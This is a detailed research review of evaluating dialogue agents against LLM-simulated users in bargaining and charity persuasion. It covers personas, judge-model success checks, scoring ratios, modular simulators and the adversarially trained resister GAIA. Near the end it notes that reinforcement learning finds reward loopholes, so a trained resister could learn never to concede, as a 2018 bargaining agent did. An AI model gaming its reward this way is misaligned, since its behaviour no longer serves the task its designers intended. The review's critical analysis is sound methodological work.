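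4. They score human-likeness with a classifier trained to tell real users from default simulated ones. They score coverage by measuring how far each real conversation is from the nearest simulated one, and the reverse, so a group of personas that all behave alike does badly.
5. A language model rewrites the program in light of the scores, and the loop repeats up to 70 times.

The following scores are for customer-service conversations with a shop, with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the user. Both run from 0 to 1.

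| Users | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Personas from a single prompt | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Personas after the loop | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Real people | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The tie on coverage overstates how well the personas do, because they come in groups of ten while the real people come in groups of three. The row for personas from a single prompt is closest to what Zhang and colleagues did, and it shows only a modest gain. On a set of coding tasks, personas of that kind covered less of the human range than the default simulator did (0.35 versus 0.57).

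Much of the improvement came from concrete habits. The default simulator wrote about 55 words per turn, while real people wrote 9 and the improved personas wrote 11. The program had moved from character sketches towards instructions such as "answer only one requested field at a time", which a model can follow without inferring how a curious or anxious person would behave.

Sixteen judges who didn't know which conversations were real took the user for a human 80.4% of the time with the improved personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the default simulator. The researchers also trained one agent only on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included conversations with the improved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second completed 36.4%.

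These users wanted the agent's help, so the method hasn't been tested on simulating people who resist, such as a reluctant donor or a seller. Most of the 19 numbers describe how somebody types, not whether they hold out for a better price. The method also needs human conversations from the same kind of task, which already exist for bargaining and charity persuasion. A version for those tasks would have to measure how often people refuse, what reasons they give, and how far they move on price.

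## Running and scoring a conversation

Once Zhang and colleagues have the personas, they can start the conversations. Each conversation needs a prompt for the simulated user, a prompt for the agent, a rule for when to stop, and a way to score the outcome. The stopping rule matters most because it also determines which conversations count as successes.

### What the two sides know

The seller's prompt first puts GPT-3.5 into "role-playing mode" as a seller in a price bargaining game. It then gives the persona, with an instruction to follow it strictly and permission to change the target price. The rest of the prompt contains the menu of resisting strategies, the item with its initial price and description, an instruction to reply with one short sentence, and the conversation so far.

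This prompt doesn't tell the seller to get a high price or set a lowest acceptable price. Zhang and colleagues describe the seller's goal as maximizing the price, but in the prompt the seller is only "trying to sell" the item at its initial price. GPT-3.5 has to make up a minimum during the conversation, so the same persona could accept $180 for a bicycle in one run and hold out for $250 in the next. The human sellers in CraigslistBargain had no assigned minimum either.

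The persuadee's prompt has the same layout but different rules. The model must pretend to know little about Save the Children and start with little willingness to donate. The persuader can influence that willingness, and the model should donate if it feels convinced.

The prompt also includes no earnings for the simulated persuadee to lose and no request for a donation amount, so the persuadee gives up nothing by agreeing to donate. Dutt and colleagues stress that human persuadees donated out of their pay, and they expected people to resist for that reason.

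The agent's prompts are shorter. The buyer gets the item, its description and its target price. The persuader's prompt states that Save the Children has its headquarters in London and fights poverty around the world, and that small donations of $1 or $2 go a long way. Both must reply in one short sentence. The buyer's planner chooses from eleven moves, such as asking a question, proposing a first price, or asking vaguely for a lower price. The agent never sees the user's persona, so it has to infer it from the user's replies.

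### Ten rounds, with a check after each

A round is one sentence from the agent and one from the user. After every round, the researchers check whether the agent has reached its goal. They stop at the first success and count ten rounds without one as a failure.

Unlike the human bargainers, the simulated user cannot leave. A simulated persuadee who says "Not today" in round three may hear seven more appeals. The success rate therefore measures whether an agent can get one yes in ten attempts, and an agent that annoys people doesn't score lower unless the simulator happens to become more stubborn.

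In the bargaining task, the judge model answers the question "Have they reached a deal?" by choosing between two sentences, one stating that the two sides have reached a deal at a certain price and the other that they haven't. If it chooses the first, that sentence also supplies the price used for scoring. This method comes from *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which prints the full prompt.

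Their prompt includes two examples about a balloon. In one, the buyer suggests meeting in the middle at $15 and the seller agrees, which is a deal. In the other, the buyer asks whether the seller can go any lower and the seller offers $15, which isn't a deal because the buyer hasn't accepted.

The check comes after the seller's sentence, so a buyer who likes the seller's price can't accept it until the next round. If the seller concedes in round ten, the conversation ends before the buyer can reply and counts as a failure.

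In the charity task, Zhang and colleagues ask the simulated persuadee, "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" and count a positive answer as a success for the agent.

### Being interested is not the same as donating

Asking someone whether they would be interested in donating is a weak test of persuasion. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) reproduces a conversation from the human charity dataset in which the persuadee asks whether the persuader has donated, and the persuader replies, "Not yet, it is something I am interested in doing though." A simulated user who gave that answer would probably count as persuaded.

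In an earlier study, *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) used the question differently. Their planner simulates several ways a conversation might continue before it picks a move. To estimate how promising a continuation was, they added the question at the end and had a language model produce ten replies as the persuadee. They scored each reply on a five-step scale: −1 for no donation, −0.5 for a negative reaction, 0 for a neutral one, 0.5 for a positive one and 1 for a donation. They then averaged the scores, so six positive reactions and four neutral ones would give 0.3.

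On that scale, a positive reaction scored half as much as a donation. Zhang and colleagues used the same question to decide when a conversation had reached its goal, and they counted any positive answer as much as a donation. Yu and colleagues also describe their method with a more direct question, "Would you like to make a donation?", which leaves less room for a polite yes.

The check can contradict the user's strategy. A persuadee who uses hesitance could promise to donate after payday, then truthfully answer that they would be interested in donating. The same round would then contain both a resisting strategy and a success. The check also includes the request to donate, so an agent that never asks for money can still succeed.

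A later study, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter ending for the same task. The conversation ends only when the simulated persuadee decides how much of their $2 earnings to give to the charity. Across two models in three configurations each, between 85% and 97% of conversations ended in a donation, but the average gift was only $0.63 to $0.76. The persuadees kept more than half of their money, so the agents had more room to improve than the success rate suggests.

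With this ending, the first amount the persuadee settles on is final, so the conversation may end at a small sum that the agent mentioned only as a starting point. Chen and colleagues compared two configurations of the same model. For 88 personas, only the first configuration mentioned less than $1 in its opening message, and it collected $0.57 on average, while the second collected $0.78. For another 96 personas, neither configuration mentioned a low amount, and the averages were $0.79 and $0.78. The researchers grouped the personas by what the agents had said, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that mentioning a small sum in the opening message reduces the amount collected.

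Zhang and colleagues' protocol has the same problem. If the persuader starts with a small request to make a larger one more likely to succeed, a yes to the small request ends the conversation before the persuader can make the larger one.

### How errors build up

Checking for success after every round gives the judge up to ten chances to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly sees a success in 3% of rounds and that its errors are independent. In a ten-round conversation where the agent never reaches its goal, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Real errors wouldn't be independent. For example, a judge that mistakes offers for acceptances would make far more errors with sellers who make many offers than with sellers who simply refuse.

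Missing a deal usually does less harm than recording a false one. If the judge misses a deal in round six, it can still detect it in round seven, and the agent loses only one turn. A false success ends the conversation, so the user's later replies can't correct it. If both errors occur at the same rate, the checks will tend to overstate success.

To reduce random errors, the researchers take ten answers to each check instead of one. Deng and colleagues score each "no deal" as −1 and each "deal" as 1, and end the conversation only if the average reaches 1, which requires all ten answers to be "deal". This rule makes false successes rare, but it can miss real deals. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being correct when there is a real deal, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time. A majority vote would detect almost all of these deals, but it would also accept doubtful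 cases, such as one in which only seven of the ten answers were "deal".

Zhang and colleagues also take ten answers, but they don't say how many must agree. In Deng and colleagues' bargaining check, ten answers matched human labels only slightly better than one (an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100, against 91.4). Repetition evens out random variation, but it can't fix a badly worded question. For example, all ten answers may be yes for a persuadee who is interested but has no intention of donating.

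### Three scores

The success rate is the share of conversations that reach the goal within ten rounds. In bargaining, any deal counts, whatever the price, so a buyer that always accepted the asking price immediately would have a perfect success rate. Deng and colleagues therefore score the price as well, writing that reaching a deal "cannot be regarded as a success" on its own.

Average turns is the mean number of rounds per conversation, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues define it as the number of turns needed to achieve the goal, which doesn't specify how to count failed conversations. Their agent with only a plain prompt succeeded in 9% of charity conversations and averaged 9.96 turns, so they presumably counted each failure as ten turns.

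Average turns counted this way partly reflects the success rate. For an agent with success rate *s*, the lowest possible average is 10 − 9*s*, reached only if every success comes in the first round. At a 9% success rate, that is about 9.2 turns. A drop in average turns may mean the agent has become faster, or just that it fails less often.

The sale-to-list ratio scores the price from the buyer's side:

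sale-to-list ratio = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the bargaining task with a road bike. The seller's target is the asking price, $285, and the buyer's is $142. If they agree on $200, the ratio is (200 − 285) / (142 − 285), or −85 / −143, which is 0.59. This means the buyer got 59% of the discount it wanted. A deal at $142 scores 1, and a deal at $285 or no deal at all scores 0.

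Dutt and colleagues use the same name for 1 minus this ratio. They subtract the buyer's target from the sale price and divide by the gap between the listed price and the buyer's target. For the road bike at $200, that is 58 / 143, or 0.41. A high value is therefore good for the seller in their paper but good for the buyer in the other.

Chen and colleagues measure the buyer's margin from the midpoint between the two targets, here $213.50. For any deal, their margin equals twice the buyer's ratio, minus 1. They also score a failed negotiation as 0, but on their scale that is the score for a deal at the midpoint.

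| Outcome for the road bike | Buyer's ratio | Seller's ratio | Margin from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $142 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deal at $200 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Deal at $213.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deal at $285 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No deal | 0 | not defined | 0 |

These conventions reward different behaviour. The buyer's ratio treats failure like paying the full asking price, as He and colleagues' scoring did, so closing at any price below $285 scores better than walking away. With the margin, a buyer that pays $250 scores worse than one that leaves. A real buyer's preference would depend on whether another bike was for sale nearby.

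Papers also define "success rate" differently. Chen and colleagues count a negotiation as a success only if the price is at or below the buyer's target. Their buyers reached an agreement in 91–97% of conversations, all of which Zhang and colleagues would have counted as successes, but met the target in only 2–29%.

The ratio also depends on how ambitious the buyer's target is. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a piece of furniture has an asking price of $150 and the buyer's target is $135. A $15 discount scores 1, the intended maximum, on the furniture but only 0.10 on the road bike. The formula has no upper limit, so a buyer who got the furniture for $120 would score 2. A few items with easy targets could therefore raise an agent's average considerably.

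Because failed negotiations count as zeros, the average ratio depends on both how often an agent makes a deal and how good its deals are. An agent that completes 40 deals in 100 conversations, with an average of 0.75 among those deals, has an average ratio of 0.30, and so does an agent that completes 60 with an average of 0.50. Dividing the average ratio by the success rate gives the average among completed deals. The average ratio and the success rate are both worth reporting because they can move in opposite directions. When Deng and colleagues trained their planner to get better prices, its average ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.34, while its success rate fell from 66% to 61%.

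### An invented negotiation

The following conversation about the road bike is invented. The seller's persona is conscientious and analytical, and the agent has a strategy planner.

In round one the planner selects "ask a question", and the buyer asks whether anyone has serviced the bike recently. The seller replies that a shop adjusted the brakes in spring, which falls under "Others". In round two the buyer proposes a first price of $140. The seller uses self-assertion and replies, "That's far too low for a hand-built frame." In round three the buyer makes a counteroffer of $165, and the seller responds with the counterargument that similar bikes sell for more than $250.

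In round four the buyer uses a comparative, asking whether the seller could come down a little. The seller responds with hesitance, saying, "Maybe, but what's the best you can do?" In round five the buyer offers $185, and the seller uses personal choice with a condition, saying, "I'd take $200 if you pick it up tonight." After each of these rounds the judge model correctly answers that there is no deal.

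In round six, the planner selects "agree with the proposal". The buyer accepts $200 and says it can be there at seven, and the seller replies, "Great, see you then." This reply again falls under "Others". The judge answers that they have reached a deal at $200.

The conversation adds one success, six turns and a ratio of 0.59 to the agent's record. Some plausible errors by the judge would change these scores. If the judge treated the seller's offer in round five as a deal, the agent would be credited with the same price in one fewer turn, even though the buyer could still have refused. If the judge recognised the deal in round six but recorded the buyer's last offer of $185 as the price, the ratio would rise to 0.70.

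### Repeating the test

Different versions of the protocol can give very different results. Yang and colleagues stop conversations after eight turns instead of ten. Their agent with only a plain prompt succeeded in 62% of charity conversations, compared with 9% for Zhang and colleagues' equivalent, but it did worse in bargaining (18.5% against 44%). The shorter limit might explain the lower bargaining score but not the higher charity score, so the models, prompts or checks must have mattered too. Anyone repeating the test should rerun all the agents under one set-up instead of reusing older scores.

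A report should give each model's exact version and its temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. Deng and colleagues name a dated release, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. They set the temperature to 0 for the buyer and seller, to make their replies repeatable, and to 1.1 for the judge, so that its ten answers could differ. Zhang and colleagues give only "GPT3.5", which could mean any of several releases. A report should give these details for the simulated user as well as the agent, because a more stubborn simulated seller lowers every agent's score.

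The report should include all prompts in full, including the agent's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably depend on the wording. Chen and colleagues, for example, forbid the persuader to invent facts or personal experiences, or to claim a donation it hasn't made. An agent without that rule has more ways to persuade, so comparing the two would be unfair. The report should also include any scripted opening. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, the conversation history contains a buyer asking the price and a seller quoting it before the agent writes anything.

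Along with the turn limit, a report should define a turn and state how many turns a failure counts as and how an offer in the last round is handled. Chen and colleagues make it less uncertain whether a deal was reached by requiring both sides to confirm the same price in consecutive messages, using a fixed marker. Either side can also declare that there is no deal. A program can detect these markers without a judge model. If a judge is still needed, the report should state the exact question it is asked, how many answers it gives and how many must agree. For the charity task, the question should ask whether there was a donation and how much it was.

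A report should also give the number of runs. With 300 conversations and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error from chance is nearly six percentage points, and larger if users with similar personas behave alike. Chen and colleagues ran each set of 200 conversations three times and reported the spread. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs was mostly between one and three points, so a two-point difference between agents in a single run is very weak evidence that one is better. Publishing the transcripts would let other researchers apply a stricter check to the same conversations, at least up to the point where the original check ended each one.

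## Making simulated users resist consistently, and checking that they do

Before comparing agents, Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 could play their users well enough. Five experts talked with the simulators and with ten real users across both tasks, producing 50 dialogues with each group. Two annotators then compared pairs of replies, one from a simulator and one from a real user, and chose the better reply or a tie. They judged naturalness (fluency and resemblance to a human) and usefulness (fit with the role instructions and the non-collaborative behaviour).

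| Judgement | Simulator preferred | Person preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, single turn | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Usefulness, single turn | 42% | 20% | 38% |
| Naturalness, multiple turns | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| Usefulness, multiple turns | 31% | 22% | 48% |

The annotators' agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but for two raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results validate GPT-3.5 as a user simulator.

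They also write that the simulators' advantage was clearest for naturalness over multiple turns, but their own figures show a larger lead in naturalness for single turns (27 percentage points) than for multiple turns (19). The protocol needs a user who keeps resisting through a whole conversation. The closest of the four measures to this is usefulness over multiple turns, where the lead was only nine points. With 50 dialogues per group, a gap that small could easily be chance.

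### Rated more natural than people

If a simulator imitated people perfectly, annotators would choose it over real people about half the time, leaving ties aside. The improved personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* came close to that result. A simulator that annotators choose over real people by 45% to 18% must differ from people in some way that annotators like.

Fluency is the most likely candidate. People type carelessly. Shim and colleagues collected fragments from real chats with language models, including "Hi ther" and "adam ol". GPT-3.5 doesn't write like that unless someone asks it to. Zhang and colleagues also prompt the simulated seller to vary its wording and never repeat itself verbatim. A real seller who won't go below $200 might type "200 firm" three times, which is realistic but unlikely to be rated as more natural than varied wording.

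The usefulness scores have a different problem. Annotators judged how well each reply fitted the kind of role instructions that the simulator sees at every turn. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the ten people received the same personas and resisting strategies. The people could hardly have followed instructions they hadn't seen, but if they did receive them, they were also playing a role, and the annotators were comparing two attempts to act out the same instructions.

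The check rules out some bad failures, since a simulator that forgot it was the seller or started helping the buyer would presumably have lost. But a simulator could win on both measures while refusing far more often than people do, or giving in to arguments that would never persuade them. The researchers had 50 dialogues of each kind, so they could have counted the resisting strategies in both sets and compared them.

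### Staying in character

He, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Before Planning*, ran a narrower check of whether a simulated user sticks to its assigned character. They thought general personality traits could be too remote from the task, so they wrote new personas for charity persuasion. Each persona combines an income (well-off or financially tight), a personality (compassionate or "rejective") and a way of deciding (rational or emotional). Each combination has an easy and a hard version, making 16 personas in total. GPT-3.5 turned these into profiles, and GPT-4o mini played both the user and the persuader.

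Three annotators read 80 of the charity conversations and judged whether the user's messages were consistent with the profile. The consistency rates were 95.8% for income, 100% for personality and 96.25% for decision type. The same check on 40 emotional-support conversations, in which the user wants the agent's help, gave rates of 85% for extraversion, 90.8% for openness and 98.3% for neuroticism.

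These numbers are high partly because the test is easy. A donor who is short of money but never mentions it hasn't contradicted the profile. He, Liao and colleagues report moderate agreement, above 0.4 on Fleiss' kappa, for every attribute. But if the annotators answered only yes or no, kappa can't be calculated for personality, because all three must have answered yes for all 80 conversations.

A harder test would hide the profile and ask a reader to infer it from the conversation. He, Liao and colleagues did something like this while building their own planner, asking ChatGPT to infer the type of user after each turn. Its guesses didn't improve as the conversations went on, and in the emotional-support task they got worse. A small model trained for the job did better, so the profiles do show in what the users type, though probably less clearly than a consistency rate of 96% suggests.

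Another check on a profile is whether it changes how conversations end. He, Liao and colleagues ran two existing agents against 80 test profiles, 40 on each side of every trait. The agents were ProCoT, which prompts a language model to reason about its next move, and PPDPP, which uses a small trained planner.

| Simulated user | ProCoT success | PPDPP success |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 77.5% | 82.5% |
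| Rejective | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Well-off | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Financially tight | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Emotional | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Rational | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Personality made a large difference, which isn't surprising, since "rejective" comes close to telling the user what to answer. Income and decision type made little difference, and the smallest gap in the table, 2.5 points, amounts to a single conversation. The annotators had rated the income trait as almost perfectly consistent, yet it barely affected whether these users gave. A simulated user can therefore portray a trait consistently even when the trait has little effect on its decisions.

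### Adding checks around the model

Prompting a language model to play an impatient user doesn't control when that user gets angry. Shim and colleagues control some of this timing by making awkward behaviour occur under set conditions. This makes their method useful here, even though their users share the agent's goal, unlike a seller or a reluctant donor.

GPT-4.1 mini writes the user's messages, and further calls to language models supervise it.

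- A tracker splits the user's goal into pieces, such as the destination, the day and the number of passengers, and records which ones the user has mentioned. If the user tries to finish with pieces missing, another call adds them to the message.
- An ending check cancels premature goodbyes. A simulated user may type "Yes, please go ahead" and end the conversation in the same message, which leaves the agent no chance to make the booking.
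- An impatience trigger looks for two events: the agent admits a failure, or the task remains unfinished after the user has supplied everything. Each event raises the probability of an outburst. After the first outburst, the user stays cynical until the end.

Shim and colleagues then tested five agents on two benchmarks, one for travel and restaurant bookings and one for airline and shop customer service. The table's last column gives the average drop in success, relative to each agent's results with cooperative users.

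| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Fall in agent success |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable requests | Adds three wishes that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection | 12% |
| Tangents | Adds small talk based on a random persona, and complains if the agent ignores it | 29% |
| Impatience | Insults the agent, threatens it or tells it to hurry, once the trigger fires | 11% |
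| Incomplete messages | Imitates fragments from real chats, or cuts a message off partway | 18% |

Agents varied widely around these averages. On the booking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 92.7% of the time with cooperative users and at least 88% of the time with each of the four behaviours. The success rate of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 48.3% to 27.2% when users went off on tangents.

Some of the damage depends on the rules of the test. Agents had 30 steps to finish, and impatient users made them use more of their messages to apologise (14% instead of 1% for GPT-4.1 mini on the booking tasks). In an earlier trial, agents could transfer the customer to a human. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and 87 of 240 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed the option because it made the other results hard to interpret. That's reasonable for a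 benchmark, though passing an angry customer to a person may sometimes be the right choice.

Shim and colleagues also built a version that only describes the behaviours in the user's prompt, without the extra checking modules, and compared the two versions on pairs of behaviours. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent on the booking tasks, the prompt-only users reduced success by about five points on average, and the users with the modules reduced it by about twelve. They call the effect of the prompt-only users minimal, which slightly understates it.

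The modules' effect varied across combinations of behaviors, which the average doesn't show. When users combined impatience with incomplete messages, the agent lost one point with the prompt-only users and thirteen with the modular users. For tangents combined with unavailable requests, the prompt-only users were slightly harder. The three biggest differences all involved incomplete messages. This makes sense because developers train chat models to write clearly, and a prompt has to work against that training, while code can cut a sentence in half regardless of what the model writes.

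Simulated users can make the agent fail more often without being more realistic. Nine annotators compared conversations from the two simulators and judged the modular one more realistic about 70% of the time. The comparison included no real users, so it can't show how closely either simulator resembles them.

Prompts alone can also expose an agent's faults. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) had GPT-4o write personas designed to strain a particular chatbot. One is "Ava the Sarcastic Traveler", who mocks the bot while looking for an average restaurant in Cambridge. They counted breakdowns, meaning replies that make it hard for the user to continue. A goal-setting assistant produced about 4 breakdowns in ten conversations with ordinary personas and 31 with challenging ones. For a tourist-information bot, the count rose only from 23 to 25, and the challenging conversations were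 longer, so the rate per reply didn't rise.

GPT-4o also did the counting, and it misjudged about a third of the replies in a test on labelled English chats. The challenging personas were also less like people in at least one respect, vocabulary variety. Human users of tourist-information services scored 73.5 on a measure of it, the ordinary personas 81.2 and the challenging ones 106.7. This difference may be acceptable for finding bugs, but it is a reason not to use the results to predict how real customers would fare.

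### What a module for a seller would do

Zhang and colleagues' simulated seller has no fixed minimum price, but a module could add one. Before the conversation starts, the module would set a minimum for the road bike of, say, $190. It would check each draft reply and request another if the seller accepted less. The tracker in Shim and colleagues' simulator makes sure that the user reveals everything, whereas a seller's tracker would block any reply that revealed the minimum.

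A simulated donor could work similarly. If the donor asks what share of the money reaches the children, a program could record the question and hold back any promise to donate until the agent has answered it. Prompts can also give the user explicit reasons to refuse, but the model still has to track them and assess whether an answer is good enough. Shim and colleagues' impatience trigger could be adapted to let the donor leave after several appeals, which Zhang and colleagues' protocol doesn't allow.

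These rules would make resistance more consistent, but they wouldn't make it realistic unless their numbers were based on how real people behave. Someone would still have to decide how low real sellers go and how many appeals a real person tolerates. If a rule were wrong, all 300 simulated users would make the same mistake.

### Training the resister as an opponent

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Battling against Tough Resister* that an agent improves as it trains while a prompted opponent stays the same, so the agent soon has little left to learn from it. Their method, GAIA, trains a persuader and a resister against each other. It covers bargaining, charity persuasion and attempts to change the mind of someone posting hate speech.

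1. Both sides begin by imitation. The researchers train one small model to predict the persuader's next strategy in labelled conversations, and another to predict the resister's. For bargaining and charity, the resister uses the labels from Dutt and colleagues. The researchers save several versions of the resister that differ in how well they predict, and use them as a pool of opponents.
2. Before each of the persuader's moves, a language model infers the resister's emotion, goal and likely next action. The persuader's planner takes these guesses into account. The resister gets no equivalent help.
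3. The two planners hold conversations. Each chooses a strategy, and a language model turns it into a sentence. On the resister's side, that model also receives a Big Five persona.
4. If the persuader scores *R*, the resister scores −*R*, which makes this a zero-sum game. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both planners towards choices that scored well.
5. To decide when to stop, the researchers hold one planner fixed and continue training the other, then swap them. They stop if neither can improve its score by more than a small amount, ε.

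A pair of planners that passes the last test is close to what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Let *V*(π, μ) be the persuader's expected score when the persuader follows policy π and the resister follows policy μ. The pair (π\*, μ\*) qualifies if, for every alternative π and μ,

*V*(π, μ\*) − ε ≤ *V*(π\*, μ\*) ≤ *V*(π\*, μ) + ε

The left half means no other persuader could gain more than ε against this resister. The right half means no other resister could reduce this persuader's score by more than ε. Continued training can try only some of the alternatives, so passing the test doesn't rule out a better policy.

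### How well the trained persuader did

In the main comparison, GAIA's persuader reached a deal in 69.3% of bargaining conversations and obtained a donation in 56.2% of charity conversations. The next best agent, TRIP, a planner that Zhang and colleagues trained against a population of simulated users, achieved 65.9% and 52.8%. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. But the charity test set has only 50 cases, so the difference there is fewer than two conversations per run through the set.

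In this comparison, the agents faced a single prompted simulator with no planner, not GAIA's trained resister, so the result shows that practising against a trained opponent helped against an ordinary one. Another experiment supports this. When the researchers trained the persuader against a resister with no planner, its success fell from 69.3% to 63.6% in bargaining and from 64.3% to 59.2% in the hate-speech task. Removing any other part of the method reduced success by less.

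They also tested agents against weak, medium and tough resisters, using the hate-speech task. The figures are success rates.

| Agent | Weak | Medium | Tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 57.3% | 52.3% | 43.7% |
| TRIP | 57.7% | 51.9% | 44.1% |
| GAIA | 60.3% | 55.8% | 49.2% |

GAIA's lead over TRIP roughly doubled, from 2.6 points against weak resisters to 5.1 against tough ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues grade a resister's toughness by how accurately its planner predicts the labelled strategies during the imitation stage, so a tough resister copies the labelled conversations well but doesn't necessarily refuse more often. These resisters were still harder for the agents, which suggests that a simulated user can become more difficult just by choosing strategies more as the original speakers did.

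The hate-speech menu weakens that interpretation. The resister chooses from the same six strategies as the persuader, and one of its instructions is to write a reply that "promotes positive values". This is odd for someone defending a hateful opinion, just as it is odd for a simulated seller to criticise the item for sale.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also argue mathematically that a more diverse set of resisters improves the persuader's worst-case result. Their proof assumes that this result rises in proportion to the set's entropy, a measure of its variety, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their experiments are better evidence. Training against a single resister instead of a diverse set reduced bargaining success by 2.8 points.

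Finally, five annotators talked with three of the agents, and five other volunteers judged the outcomes. GAIA succeeded in 59% of these bargaining conversations, TRIP in 54% and PPDPP in 48%. This tests the persuader against people, but nobody compared the trained resister with people.

### A seller who would rather not sell

The missing comparison matters because the scoring gives the resister incentives that real donors don't have. In charity persuasion, the persuader gets 1 for a donation and −1 for a failure, and loses 0.1 for every turn. The resister gets the opposite, so it scores highest by refusing to the end and prolonging the conversation as much as possible. Many people in the original charity study were happy to give, and a busy person who wasn't would probably try to end the conversation quickly.

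The problem is worse in bargaining, where the seller scores highest by not selling. When there is a deal, the persuader, who is the buyer, scores the sale-to-list ratio, which is 0 at the full asking price. When there is no deal, the persuader gets −1. Leaving aside the turn penalty, a seller with the reversed score gets 0 for selling the $285 road bike at $285 and 1 for not selling it. (The paper also gives another formula for the price score during training, but no deal is the seller's best outcome under that one too.) Someone who advertises a bicycle usually wants to sell it. He and colleagues allowed for this when they scored human bargaining by giving both sides −1 when talks collapsed, so their game wasn't zero-sum.

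Reinforcement learning tends to find such loopholes. A trained resister could learn never to concede, as He and colleagues' bargaining agent did in 2018. GAIA limits the drift somewhat, because training changes only the choice of strategy and a separate language model still writes the sentences. But this also makes the problem harder to notice, because a resister that chose self-assertion at every turn would still refuse in fluent, varied English and could do well on a naturalness test like Zhang and colleagues'.

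Two precautions would help. The first is to report how often the trained resister uses each strategy, next to the frequencies that Dutt and colleagues found in people. The second, common in reinforcement learning, is to subtract a penalty from the resister's reward when its choices move too far from those of the model it started as. Here the starting model imitates labelled conversations, so the penalty would pull the resister back towards them. For bargaining, the seller should also score higher for a sale at a good price than for no sale.

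### Choosing between the three

| | Cost | Control | Evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Lowest: one prompt and one model call per user turn | Weak: the model decides when and how much to resist | Annotators find the replies natural and in character |
| Added modules | Moderate: extra calls at each turn, and rules written for each task | Strong for behaviour that a program can check, such as a minimum price | Annotators prefer them to prompting alone, but for users who share the agent's goal |
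| Trained opponent | Highest: labelled conversations and many rounds of simulated play | Indirect: the researcher sets the score and training finds the behaviour | None reported for the resister |

Comparing six agents against 300 users on two tasks takes up to 36,000 user turns, and each check that runs at every turn adds as many model calls. A simulated user trained to resist takes little extra computation to run, but training it requires labelled conversations, which a new task might not have. GAIA needed 3,090 of them for bargaining and 300 for charity before the two sides could start playing.

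Prompted users with a few simple modules are probably the best choice for comparing agents. Giving them a fixed minimum price and a way to leave would fix two known faults in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, and other researchers could read the rules and argue about them. A trained resister is better suited to practice, or to a separate stress test whose scores are left out of the average. An agent that holds up against an opponent with no interest in agreeing is robust, but its success rate in that test is a poor guide to how it would do with someone who wants to sell a bicycle.

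## What the tests found about existing agents

Zhang and colleagues tested five existing agents, four of which had some way of planning their next move, against their prompted users. The best planner, PPDPP, raised the success rate from 44% to 59% in bargaining and from 9% to 32% in charity persuasion. Most of that gain came from certain kinds of simulated user. These scores all date from the GPT-3.5 era. Models from 2025 and 2026 close far more deals in newer tests, but each still bargains in much the same way with everyone.

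### How each agent picks its next move

- **Standard** is the agent with only a plain prompt and no planner.
- **ProCoT** asks the language model to assess the conversation and pick one move from the fixed menu. The model then writes a reply that carries out the move.
- **ICL-AIF** has a coach. After each conversation, a second copy of GPT-3.5 reads the transcript and makes three one-sentence suggestions. The agent carries the latest 20 into its next conversation, which is roughly the advice from its last seven.
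- **GDP-MCTS**, the planner by Yu and colleagues, simulates possible continuations before each move. It spends more attempts on moves that look good, and then makes the move that did best. Its designers built it for charity persuasion, and Zhang and colleagues adapted the instructions for bargaining.
- **PPDPP**, the planner by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, uses a small trained model (BERT, from 2018), which learned by practising on one simulated user.

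None of the five agents explicitly models the person it is talking to. ICL-AIF even reuses advice that the coach gave about other people.

### More deals or better prices

The table gives the five agents' scores. The ratio per completed deal isn't in the paper; it is the sale-to-list ratio divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Bargaining success | Sale-to-list ratio | Ratio per completed deal | Average turns, bargaining | Charity success | Average turns, charity |
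|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 7.73 | 9% | 9.96 |
| ProCoT | 60% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 7.62 | 18% | 9.90 |
| ICL-AIF | 34% | 0.25 | 0.73 | 8.42 | 17% | 9.91 |
| GDP-MCTS | 44% | 0.24 | 0.54 | 7.63 | 25% | 9.74 |
| PPDPP | 59% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 6.72 | 32% | 9.20 |

PPDPP had the best overall sale-to-list ratio, but about three-quarters of its lead over Standard came from closing more deals. It was only slightly better at haggling, with an average ratio of 0.54 on completed deals, against 0.50 for Standard.

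ICL-AIF made the fewest deals and got the best prices. At its ratio of 0.73, it would pay about $180 for the $285 road bike, while PPDPP would pay about $208 and ProCoT about $230. The coach's prompt probably explains both results, because it focuses on how the buyer could get a lower price and doesn't mention reaching a deal.

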